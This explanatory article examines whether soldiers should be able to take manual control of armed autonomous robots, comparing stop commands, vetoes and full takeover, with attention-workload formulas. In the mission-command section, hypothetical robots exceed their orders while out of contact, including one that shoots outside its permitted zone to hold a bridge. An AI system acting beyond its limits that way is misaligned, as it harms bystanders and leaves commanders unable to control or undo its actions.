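# Manual control of robot soldiers: whether soldiers should be able to take over armed autonomous robots at any time

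## Robot soldiers and the ways people control them

A robot soldier is an armed mobile robot that does a soldier's work on the ground, whether on tracks, wheels or legs. An early example is the Schneider Crocodile, a remote-controlled vehicle that the French army deployed in the First World War (Noone, 2026, *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*). A person had to steer such machines the whole way. Software can now do some of the driving and watching, and it can also pick out a target and fire at it. Soldiers, lawmakers and diplomats therefore disagree about how far a person must still be able to intervene. One proposal is that soldiers should be able to take manual control of a robot soldier at any time, which means taking over the steering, the aiming and the trigger.

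Supporters of the proposal want someone to be able to catch a mistake before it kills anyone, and someone to answer for the attack afterwards. The usual objections are practical. An operator (the person assigned to supervise or steer one or more robots) may be watching a different robot when the mistake happens. The radio link may be down, or the enemy may have hacked it. A frightened soldier looking through a camera with a narrow view may shoot worse than the software would. Most of the difficulty comes from requiring control "at any time", since few people object to manual control that works when conditions are good.

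### Loops and overrides

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It does not have to move by itself. A fixed gun turret meets the definition if it fires at whatever its sensor classifies as an enemy, but a robot that drives itself and then waits for a person to fire does not.

People who work on robot soldiers say a human is "in the loop" if the robot attacks only after a person approves, and "on the loop" if it attacks unless a person intervenes. The same hardware can often run either way, so the phrases describe a setting more than a type of robot.

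An override is any act by a person that replaces or cancels what the robot would otherwise do. Three kinds matter here, and an example helps to distinguish them. A tracked robot with a machine gun guards a road junction at night, with its operator on the loop. Its thermal camera detects two people walking towards it with something long between them. The software classifies them as enemy soldiers with a launcher, and the operator's screen shows that the robot will fire in ten seconds. The operator thinks the object could be a stretcher.

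- With a **stop command**, the operator halts the robot and its weapon, and nothing else happens. The two people live, whoever they are. The junction then has no guard until somebody restarts the robot.
- With a **veto**, the operator cancels this one attack and leaves the robot running. It goes on watching the road, and it will fire at the next group unless the operator objects again. If the designers forgot to make a veto last, it may announce an attack on the same two people a few seconds later.
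- With **manual control**, the operator steers the robot, aims its weapon and decides when it fires. The operator can swing the camera round, roll forward for a better view, find that it is a stretcher and back out of the way. Or the operator can find that it is a launcher after all, and shoot.

Only manual control lets the operator do something the software has not proposed. It is also the most demanding kind of control for the operator, who needs a usable picture, free hands, a working link and enough time to understand what is on the screen.

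Keeping a human in the loop and allowing manual control are separate choices, although people often confuse them. A robot has a human in the loop but no manual control if its operator can approve an attack but cannot drive it. A robot that soldiers can take over at any time may still carry out attacks on its own if no one intervenes.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

People arguing about these weapons often use the phrase "meaningful human control", which means that people must have enough understanding, time and power over a weapon to be responsible for its attacks. The phrase goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British campaign group that wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The group was responding to Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, who had pledged in the House of Lords in March 2013 that the operation of weapons systems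 "will always be under human control".

Article 36 welcomed the pledge but doubted that it meant much. The Ministry of Defence had described, in a 2011 doctrine note, an unmanned aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. The ministry added that letting such an aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be only a small technical step, and entirely legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. Somebody would still have chosen the area and the mission, so a minister could call even that "human control". Article 36 argued that setting a mission's parameters was clearly not enough. The government held that existing humanitarian law could regulate such weapons, and it had no plans to call for a ban.

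The word "meaningful" was meant to close that gap, and the group attached three requirements to it. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about what is in the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object, what the mission is for and what the weapon will do there. Second, a person has to start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements apply to each individual attack. One attack may include several objects, but the group considers control no longer meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each needed timely thought. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) wrote that, at a minimum, control must involve more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

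UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, observed that the phrase was soon spreading without the qualifier "over individual attacks". Some readers took it to mean control over weapon systems, and others took it to mean control over those systems' critical functions. UNIDIR thought each reading could be valid as long as people said which one they meant.

The ability to take manual control at any time is not enough for meaningful human control in Article 36's original sense. A robot with its operator on the loop starts attacks without a positive action by anybody, so it fails the group's second requirement even if the operator could take over at any moment. Article 36 also never asked that the operator be able to drive the robot. A robot that waits for approval and shows the operator good reasons for each proposed target might meet the group's requirements without manual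 driving controls.

### What armies have in late 2026

The best evidence about robot soldiers in combat comes from Ukraine, where ground robots mostly carry supplies and wounded people. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* gives defence ministry counts that rise from 7,511 missions in January 2026 to 25,143 in August. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) puts the October count above 30,000. UNITED24 Media reports only "dozens" of assault missions by robots with gun turrets, out of about 111,000 missions in eight months. That is around one in a thousand if "dozens" is taken literally, but the word may well understate the number or leave out defensive work.

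Soldiers do use armed robots to kill. The National (2026) describes the Droid TW-12.7, a remotely operated tracked robot with night vision and a 12.7 mm Browning machine gun, built by the Ukrainian firm Devdroid. According to Noone, operators north of Dobropillya used three aerial drones and two ground robots with heavy machine guns to kill a five-man Russian squad that had slipped behind Ukrainian lines. For The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, Reuters journalists visited NC13, a ground-robot unit of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, and watched operators in a command centre use handheld controllers to rake a tree line with a robot's machine gun. The corps wants to replace about a third of its frontline troops with robots by the end of the year. The same report notes that ground robots struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a trench or a building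 as infantry can.

The most famous case is a robot that held a position for 45 days. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) identifies it as a Droid TW-12.7 and places it at a contested intersection in the summer of 2025, while Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* dates the deployment to late 2025. Both rely on statements by the Ukrainian army. No soldier stood at the position, but drones flew overhead continuously and sent targets to a remote operator, and people had to maintain and reload the robot every 48 hours.

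Larger attacks have succeeded less consistently. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated the assault. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosive charges among the robots' loads. Its title attributes the account to Russian sources, so the figure of 28 deserves some caution. Russia also fields ground robots, but how many is uncertain. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) also gives the Ukrainian General Staff's tally of 3,213 since 2022. The tally for the longer period is smaller, so the two can hardly cover the same thing.

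Wherever these accounts describe how the Ukrainian machines work, people steer them and fire their weapons. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) similarly reports that most ground robots still depend on a remote operator with a constant control link, and that any autonomy they have tends to cover specific tasks. Manual control is already normal for such robots, so a rule that soldiers must be able to take over at any time would change almost nothing, except when the link fails.

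The rule starts to matter when software does the driving and the shooting, and armies have two reasons to move that way. The first is that jamming threatens the links that remote steering needs, and an autonomous robot can manage without a link. Robert Tollast, a land-warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that he expects the Ukrainians to work hard on full autonomy and probably to solve it at scale. It may take a while, because even good machine vision copes badly with the churned-up ground of no man's land. The second reason is the number of robots. Griessel (2026) reports in *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* that Ukraine may receive 50,000 ground robots in 2026, and an army with that many will not want to give each one a full-time driver. Griessel adds that manufacturers follow no common standard, which makes the robots hard to operate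 at scale.

Humanoid robots get more attention than tracked robots but have achieved much less. The US Army opened its xTechHumanoid competition in August 2025. *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers* (Hepburn, 2025) describes its aim as prototypes that could work alongside soldiers, with up to $490,000 in prizes and up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts, which is very little by military standards. The Army named five winners on September 11, 2026, according to the official release carried by Targeted News Service. TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026) reports that they came from 103 proposals and that only one, Alex, is a complete humanoid. Built by a research institute in Florida, Alex has 29 joints, ballistic protection and a mix of AI and human control. The other winners offered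 two power systems, fingertip sensors and software.

China's plans are more ambitious, but there is just as little evidence that robots have been fielded. *From dance floor to war* (Baptista, 2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 100 procurement notices, studies, patents and other records, which found that the military was testing humanoids against battlefield requirements. Reuters found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational Chinese unit. One of the studies, from the National University of Defense Technology, modelled six "combat robots" clearing a building with ground troops, using equipment that the researchers expected within five to ten years. The study did not specify rules of engagement or how the robots would deal with civilians. An article in the military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, discussed how a robot might get authority to fire on a living target that a human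 had verified. *Robot Soldiers In The Making* (Sruti, 2026) covers a Chinese humanoid for reconnaissance, combat engineering and hazardous work that was unveiled in early December, but the unveiling is little evidence that the robot is in service.

In September 2026, Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called for the first "confirmed battlefield result using a humanoid robot" within six months, which suggests that nobody had one yet. Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, mentions the call along with reports that two Phantom Mk1 humanoids, from the American company Foundation Robotics, have been undergoing tests in Ukraine. He expects wheeled and tracked robots to remain cheaper and simpler than humanoids. For the next few years, the robot soldier to plan for is probably a small tracked vehicle with a mounted gun.

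The United States is also building an organisation for such weapons. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment across the services (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command does not exist yet, but an interim team, Project Agincourt, is preparing it. An internal Pentagon memo calls for a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027, and initial operations by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command of this rank needs legislation from Congress, though according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress passes none.

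### One operator and four robots

A fictional example, with illustrative numbers, makes the proposal easier to judge. Nine soldiers hold the edge of a village where some civilians still live. They have four armed tracked robots, each roughly the size of a Droid TW-12.7 and similarly armed. One robot guards the road junction from the earlier scene, and the others cover a field, a tree line and a footbridge. One of the soldiers is the operator, who supervises all four robots by radio from a cellar 500 metres back.

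Unlike the Droid, these robots can drive between positions, pick out people and vehicles, and attack by themselves. Each announces an attack ten seconds before it fires. The squad leader can set them to wait for approval or to fire unless the operator intervenes. Suppose that the army buying them wants to write into the contract that a soldier can take manual control at any time. Its staff would have to work through roughly these steps:

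1. Decide which override each robot needs, since a stop command or a veto may do the job in some situations and fail in others.
2. Work out how much attention manual control takes, and what the other three robots do while the operator is driving one.
3. Pick a controller that the operator can use with cold hands and under fire.
4. Check whether ten seconds is long enough to notice the message, understand the scene and take over.
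5. Settle what a robot does when the link breaks, and how to keep the enemy from using the same takeover function.
6. Test whether the operator's interventions actually reduce errors, given that a person can also cancel a correct attack or take over and hit the wrong target.
7. Name the people who may take over, and the people who answer for the result.
8. Compare the finished design with the law of war and with military policy, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons.

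## Choosing between a stop command, a veto and full manual control

The army in the example has to decide what its soldiers must be able to do when a robot is about to make a mistake. Some people want soldiers to be able to take full manual control at any time. Others think a stop command or a veto is enough, or that the control that matters happens before anyone switches the robot on. A newer proposal is to command robots roughly as officers command soldiers. Governments have not settled the matter, and Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, expected both countries to resist negotiations on binding rules.

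### Manual control at any time

The moral case for manual control is that a person should make the decision to kill. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) reports that some critics, including the Holy See, think it is wrong to let a machine decide whether a person lives or dies, however advanced the machine is. But a robot that soldiers can take over may still attack on its own, so anyone who accepts this argument should ask for a person to start every attack, whether or not that person can also drive the robot.

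A better argument for manual control is that it lets the operator gather more information before deciding. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, describes a man firing a rifle who looks like a hostile target. A quick look around might show that he is shooting a wolf that hunts his goats. Sharkey uses the example to show that people who judge quickly rely on the evidence in front of them and don't notice what is missing. An operator who can only veto has to judge from whatever the robot's camera happens to show, while one with manual control can move the robot to look around.

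This is a good reason to let operators move the robot and its camera, but a weaker reason to let them fire its gun, since that doesn't help them see more. An army worried only about wrongful attacks could get most of the benefit by locking the gun whenever an operator starts driving.

Soldiers who work beside an armed robot also need protection from it. The US military sent SWORDS, a small robot with a machine gun, to Iraq in 2007 and ended the programme after the robot began moving its gun chaotically, according to Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019). Manual control might not stop the gun in such a case, since the operator's commands may have to pass through the same faulty motors and electronics. A switch that cuts power to the gun would be more useful.

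People also make terrible mistakes with weapons they fully control. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) argues for human judgment, though its title refers to such a mistake. An operator who is driving one robot is also not watching the others, so every takeover uses attention that the squad may need elsewhere.

### A stop command or a veto

Navies have relied for decades on being able to switch a weapon off. The Aegis system on American warships tracks threats in the air, and a person normally has to press the button to fire. In an emergency, the crew can set the computer to launch interceptor missiles on its own, but a supervisor can turn it off at any time (Breaking Defense, *Fear & Loathing In AI*, 2019). *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive systems. Nobody demands that crews be able to steer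 the interceptors manually. A stop command is also simple to learn, and it deals directly with the worst error, such as shooting a stretcher party, because a stopped robot cannot fire.

Naval systems are a limited guide here because they mostly shoot at missiles and rockets. A robot with a machine gun at a road junction is there largely to shoot people, and it may encounter civilians carrying a patient. The Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons allowed supervised autonomous weapons for defence, but they could not select people as targets unless senior officials approved an exception.

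A public argument about whether a veto counts as control broke out in early 2019. The US Army had asked companies for ideas for its Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, or ATLAS, meant to help ground vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster" than crews could manually. The news site Quartz reported that the Army wanted to turn tanks into "AI-powered killing machines". Stuart Russell, an AI scientist at Berkeley who campaigns for a ban on such weapons, told Breaking Defense that the Army's phrase was essentially the United Nations' definition of lethal autonomy. The word "engage" caused part of the trouble, because soldiers use it for anything from destroying a target to talking to a village elder. The Army added a paragraph to the request promising to follow the Pentagon's policy, but did not change the programme.

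The US reassurances about armed robots added to the confusion. BBC's *US seeks to allay fears over killer robots* reported that the rules required a human finger on every trigger, but also that humans would keep the power to veto a robot's actions. The first puts a person "in the loop", where the robot can't fire without them, while the second only puts a person "on the loop", where they can stop a robot that acts on its own. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who works on military technology, told Breaking Defense that the policy did not require a human in the loop, although many people wrongly believed it did.

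Sharkey objected in particular to the word "veto". In comments included in DSIAC's *U.S. Army Clarifies Rules on Autonomous Armed Robots* (2019), he said he would not call it meaningful human control if the weapon chose the target and the person could only cancel the choice. He wanted a person to deliberate before every attack about whether each potential target was legitimate.

ATLAS had no veto in this sense. It would detect potential targets, judge whether they were hostile and aim a 50 mm cannon, but it had no physical connection to the trigger, so a person had to fire. Breaking Defense also reported that the Army's acquisition chief might explore a less hands-on version in future. ATLAS was meant to save time in the steps before firing. In an Abrams tank, the commander picks a target, and the gunner then puts it in the cross-hairs, selects a weapon, enters the ammunition type into the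 ballistic computer, measures the distance with a laser and fires (Breaking Defense, 2020). A trained crew does all this in seconds. Much of it is drudgery, but it also keeps the gunner's eyes on the target, and a faster system may reduce the time the gunner spends looking.

Sharkey had already explained in 2018 why a veto troubled him. His guidelines divide the control of weapons into five levels:

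1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey considers level 1 ideal and would accept level 2 if the person has enough time to deliberate. He rejects the rest. He rejects level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. He cites an experiment on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators at level 3 became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. Level 4 adds time pressure, which makes people suppress their doubts. It also reverses the default, so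 the attack goes ahead if the operator is distracted, wounded or unsure. Sharkey thinks this undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians.

The argument about the default seems right, and it is the best reason not to rely on a veto near civilians. The case against level 3 is weaker. Operators do worse when the computer is wrong, but an army would also need to know how often they would have been wrong without it. ATLAS, as Breaking Defense described it, is at about level 3, as is any robot that waits for approval, so ruling out level 3 would exclude some careful designs as well as careless ones.

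This scale has no separate level for robots that an operator can take over at any time. A robot that fires after ten seconds unless someone intervenes operates at level 4 until the operator takes the controls, and at something like level 1 afterwards. If one operator supervised four such robots, most of their attacks would probably happen at level 4.

Even Sharkey wants a stop command. His five necessary conditions for meaningful human control include a way to suspend or abort an attack quickly, alongside deliberation. Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* notes wide agreement that control must amount to more than a chance to abort at the last moment. Horowitz and Scharre think that requiring a way to abort is unrealistic, because people have never been able to recall a rock once they have thrown it. This is a fair point about projectiles, but it hardly applies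 to the squad's robots, because a stop command can work during the ten seconds before the gun fires.

### Limits set before the robot is switched on

Merel Ekelhof, who has studied military targeting through interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, argues that people miss where control lies when they look only at the operator. In ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, she gives the example of an F-16 pilot ordered to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Military staff have already vetted the target and estimated the harm to civilians. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies within range and presses the release switch when the computer suggests it. Satellite signals then guide the bombs. The pilot will typically not see the target, and does not gather intelligence about it or do any legal analysis.

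If this attack is under human control, the pilot shares that control with intelligence staff, legal advisers and commanders. Ekelhof calls this distributed control. Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* extends the idea to the weapon's designers and the planner who authorised its use in a particular area.

Horowitz and Scharre also emphasize what people know when they decide to use a weapon. In their example, someone who fires a weapon by pressing a button every time a light bulb goes on has no meaningful control over it. A pilot who launches a missile that nobody can call back may still have plenty of control, provided they understand how the missile behaves and know enough about the target to judge whether the attack is lawful. Horowitz and Scharre add that the army must have tested the weapon and trained its users properly.

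For a robot soldier, this approach means limiting what it may attack, where and for how long. The squad leader could set the robot to fire only at vehicles inside the field, and only until dawn. If no civilian has reason to drive there at night, the squad leader has made most of the decision in advance, and manual control adds little.

The road junction is a much harder case. Ekelhof's planners approved one compound, and the bombs flew to its coordinates. Nobody can approve an attack on the two people with the long object in advance, because nobody knows they are coming. The squad leader can only approve a type of target, such as soldiers with launchers, and the software then has to determine whether these two people fit that type, which is the step that may go wrong. Ekelhof accepts that the pilot's role in following the law may be very different when targets appear unexpectedly.

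Advance planning is also demanding for commanders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. The list includes the possible presence of civilians, the weapon's ability to comply with the law in that place, and the chance that the enemy will seize control of it. It also includes whether the general or the staff could deactivate the weapon immediately if conditions required it, so a stop command is useful even to a commander who relies on planning.

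### Commanding robots like subordinates

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that armies should aim to command robots rather than control them. They start from mission command, a doctrine many Western armies say they follow. A commander explains the purpose of a mission, the result to achieve and the risk to accept, and leaves subordinates to decide how to carry it out. They propose giving robots orders of this kind, within limits the army has tested and certified.

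Critics of manual control argue that an army wastes much of what it paid for if it buys an autonomous robot and then supervises its every action. They add that supervision slows decisions and needs a continuous radio link, which an enemy can attack. They are also not persuaded that nobody would be responsible for a robot's actions, because a chain of human decisions always leads up to its deployment.

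In a fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander picks one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that the message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news partway through the detour and approves, and the soldier reaches surgery.

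The story includes no decision to attack anyone, which is a serious gap in the argument. The behaviour that is praised as disciplined initiative is a robot exceeding its limits while out of contact. A commander can approve a detour afterwards or order the vehicle to turn round. But suppose the robot at the footbridge may fire only at armed people on the far bank. It loses its link and shoots someone on the near bank because its software calculates that this will help to hold the bridge. The commander cannot undo the shooting by refusing to approve it afterwards.

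Hepworth and colleagues also rely too heavily on their story as evidence. In 2020, Robert Bunker answered "yes and no" to whether shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative could apply to machines. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to "yes", with some qualifications, based on their story. But the vehicle in the story interprets its orders correctly because they wrote it that way. For mutual trust, they and Bunker both answer "no".

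Robots also differ from subordinates in that nobody can punish them. This may matter less than it seems, since armies punish soldiers partly because they can't rewrite a soldier's habits directly. They can test a robot for months, withdraw every copy after one bad shooting and correct the software in all of them. For mistakes that testers can foresee, this could work better than punishing one soldier at a time.

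Mission command, however, is meant for situations that nobody foresaw. Soldiers in such situations know they will have to explain their actions afterwards, so they have a reason to be careful even where their orders give no guidance. A robot has no such reason unless its designers managed to build in something with the same effect. Its behaviour may also give a false impression of what they built in. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in the reward function that shaped its behaviour, while the soldiers think it is loyal, like a dog. A private who shoots stretcher-bearers against orders also bears part of the blame, but if a robot does so, its part must fall on some person or on nobody.

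The comparison with human soldiers works reasonably well for choosing a route but poorly for choosing whom to shoot. It offers some support for the simpler overrides, the stop command and the veto, because commanders already have something like both over their soldiers. A lieutenant can order a soldier to cease fire or to leave one group of people alone, but cannot aim the soldier's rifle. Commanders can do without manual control because soldiers have their own judgment and are accountable for how they use it.

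### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers of technology at Delft, propose a test of control that does not depend on who is operating the machine. They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting out of a phobia may fail the reasons condition, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the ownership condition. For autonomous systems, these conditions become tracking and tracing, and meaningful human control requires both.

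Tracking means that the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must do so when circumstances change, as well as in ordinary conditions. If there were children at the target, for example, the system would have to detect them and change its behaviour. The paper describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without fail, but was found to be responding to the snow behind the wolves. Similarly, a robot that recognises launchers by their length would seem reliable until it mistook a stretcher for a launcher.

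Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. In one example, the programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so no one person has both kinds of understanding. The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame because a machine made the decision.

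A stop command improves tracking only a little. It makes the robot respond to one reason, that it should not be doing what it is doing, but the robot also stops responding to the good reasons for guarding the junction. The command helps with tracing in one respect, because almost anyone can understand what it does.

A veto is more precise than a stop command because it blocks one action and lets the robot continue the rest of its task, but it cannot make the robot respond to a threat that the software has missed. A veto that lapses after a few seconds fails badly, because the robot resumes the blocked action while the operator's reason for blocking it still holds. For example, if the operator vetoed an attack because the target was a stretcher, the robot would go back to attacking the stretcher. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) makes the related point that a design undermines meaningful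 control if it stops human decisions from taking effect.

Full manual control has the most potential for tracking, because the operator can look for new facts and act on any reason, including a reason to attack. This potential lasts only while someone is controlling the robot.

A robot that anyone could steer can still fail both conditions. Suppose the squad's robots have an excellent controller, a perfect link and a takeover time of under a second. The manufacturer's engineers know that the software sometimes mistakes stretchers for launchers on a thermal camera, but they leave the fault in because the operator can always take over. The operator has had two days of training, believes the software can recognise a stretcher, and takes over only when a robot gets stuck in mud. One night the screen displays a notice that a robot will attack two soldiers carrying a launcher. The operator sees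 no reason to doubt it and does not take over, and the robot fires on a stretcher party.

The operator could have steered that robot at any moment. It failed tracking because its behaviour depended on the shape of an object, not on whether the people were fighting. It failed tracing because the operator responsible for using the weapon did not understand it, and the engineers who did understand it did not think its use was their responsibility. Manual control made this worse by giving the engineers an excuse not to take responsibility.

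Conversely, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open that a highly autonomous weapon could in principle meet both conditions if people who understand it restrict it to suitable operations. In 2018 they did not think that a robot could meet them while starting its own attacks, unsupervised, in an unstructured environment. An attack can also meet both conditions and still be wrong. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both and is plainly guilty.

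The tracking and tracing conditions are too vague to copy into a contract. Their proponents accept that the setting determines whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. The army could test tracking in a trial where the robot encounters stretchers, ladders and launchers at different distances and in different weather. For tracing, it could require a named officer to study the results and sign for the robot's use.

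### Overrides for the squad's four robots

The four robots do not all need the same override. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose if-then rules that set how much human control the law should require, based on the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its task. They slightly modify Sharkey's levels. At their level 4, a supervisor can override the program's choices and abort the attack, but they do not mention the restricted time in Sharkey's version.

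In the example, the field robot could attack vehicles by itself until dawn, with a veto for the operator in case a lost ambulance turns up. The robot at the tree line is likely to meet people on foot, perhaps including the squad's own patrols, so it should wait for approval before each attack. The robots at the junction and the footbridge should also wait, because civilians pass there. Their operator also needs to be able to drive them and move their cameras to see well enough to judge whether to approve an attack.

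Whether the operator at the junction should also control the gun depends on which mistakes the army fears. Locking the gun during a takeover protects the stretcher party, but it also leaves the operator unable to fire if they drive closer and find that what the software classified as a stretcher is a launcher. An army that needs the junction defended will probably want full manual control there, and will have to train the operator to shoot through a camera. All four robots should have a stop command, because a soldier standing next to a malfunctioning gun has no time to look at a screen.

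## Working out how much attention manual control takes

An operator who drives the junction robot towards a possible stretcher party may spend a minute or more looking through one camera. During that time nobody is supervising the other three robots. The operator is also unlikely to notice someone coming down the cellar steps, so another soldier may have to stand guard. Robotics researchers have a simple formula for how many robots one person can supervise, and the army can use it to estimate how a takeover affects the rest of the group.

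### Neglect time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, wanted to compare robots by how much human attention they need. They describe a very simple robot that drives in one direction until it reaches a tree or a rock, then stops and waits for instructions. Its neglect time is how long it can work acceptably without its operator's attention, and its interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again.

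Each robot takes up a share of the operator's time equal to its interaction time divided by the sum of the two times. Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can keep working at once, is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

While one robot works alone, the operator can deal with others. Dividing the neglect time by the interaction time gives the number of other robots the operator can handle, and adding 1 for the first robot gives the total.

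Suppose each of the squad's robots can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. The fan-out, the number of robots one operator can in theory handle, is 120 / 30 + 1 = 5. Four robots need 120 seconds of attention out of every 150, or 80% of the operator's time.

Manual control pushes the neglect time towards zero, because a robot steered by hand does nothing useful once its operator looks away. The fan-out is then about 1. Each remotely steered robot fighting in Ukraine therefore probably needs roughly one operator while it is moving or shooting, even if the operator can leave it alone while it sits and watches a road.

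The operator spends very little of the interaction time moving the controls. He or she also has to choose a robot, understand its situation, decide what it should do and turn that decision into commands. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that understanding the situation limits fan-out more than anything else. Someone who switches to a new robot sees the view from its camera, but has to remember or find out what is beside and behind it. A display that shows all this could save a lot of time. If it cut the interaction time from 30 seconds to 20, the four robots would need 57% of the operator's time.

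Letting each robot work alone for 180 seconds would have the same effect, but neglect time is easy to manipulate. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen it by making the robot drive more slowly. It gets shorter when there are more obstacles, or when the operator doesn't trust the robot and intervenes early.

Acceptable performance is also hard to define for an armed robot. A robot parked at the junction might watch the road for an hour without trouble, then announce an attack on a stretcher party and need the operator's attention within ten seconds. An average neglect time of 120 seconds doesn't reflect such sudden demands. With the numbers above, there is a 60% chance that the operator is dealing with one of the other three robots when the announcement comes.

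### What the other three robots do during a takeover

Suppose the operator attends to the robots in the order junction, field, tree line, footbridge, spending 30 seconds on each. That leaves 30 seconds free before the next round. Just after finishing with the footbridge, the operator sees something odd at the junction and drives the robot there for three minutes.

The field robot reaches the end of its neglect time after one minute, the tree-line robot after a minute and a half, and the footbridge robot after two minutes. The operator then goes back to them in the same order, and each has waited two minutes when its turn comes. If the takeover had lasted only one minute, none of them would have waited, because it would have fitted into the free time and the junction robot's own turn. But that is only because the takeover started at a good time. If it had started when the field robot was already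 due for attention, even a one-minute takeover would have made all three wait a minute.

The effect of the wait depends on how the squad leader has set each robot. The tree-line and footbridge robots need approval to attack, so they can't fire to defend the squad while the operator is busy with the takeover at the junction, and enemy soldiers could cross the footbridge. The field robot attacks vehicles unless the operator vetoes, so it can still fire, but nobody is there to stop it if the vehicle is a lost ambulance.

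The army has to decide in advance what should happen while the field robot's operator is driving another robot. It could make the field robot wait for approval, although this leaves the field undefended. It could let the field robot carry on without approval, if the squad leader is confident that only enemy vehicles will come. Or it could send alerts from the robots the operator isn't driving to a second trained soldier, which is probably the best answer if the squad can spare one.

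Takeovers also add up over an hour. Routine visits to four robots take 80% of the operator's time, which leaves 12 minutes in an hour free. A robot doesn't need its visits while somebody is driving it, so 12 free minutes allow 15 minutes of driving. But that would keep the operator busy for the whole hour, and nobody can work at full capacity for long. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people who were busy for more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. The squad's operator already exceeds 70% with routine visits alone.

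| Robots per operator | Time needed for routine supervision | Driving that fits in an hour | Driving that fits if the operator is busy at most 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 45 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| 3 | 60% | 30 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 4 | 80% | 15 minutes | none |
| 5 | 100% | none | none |

These figures all depend on the illustrative times of 120 and 30 seconds, so an army would have to measure both for its own robots, ideally with tired soldiers at night.

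### Robots that wait in a queue

The fan-out formula is too optimistic even when nobody takes manual control. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, list three assumptions behind it: robots ask for help one at a time and get it instantly, the operator is never idle while a robot needs attention, and the operator always attends to the right robot.

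None of these is realistic. Two robots may need help at once, and people can work on only one complex problem at a time, so one robot has to wait. A robot may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. Cummings and her colleagues therefore added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

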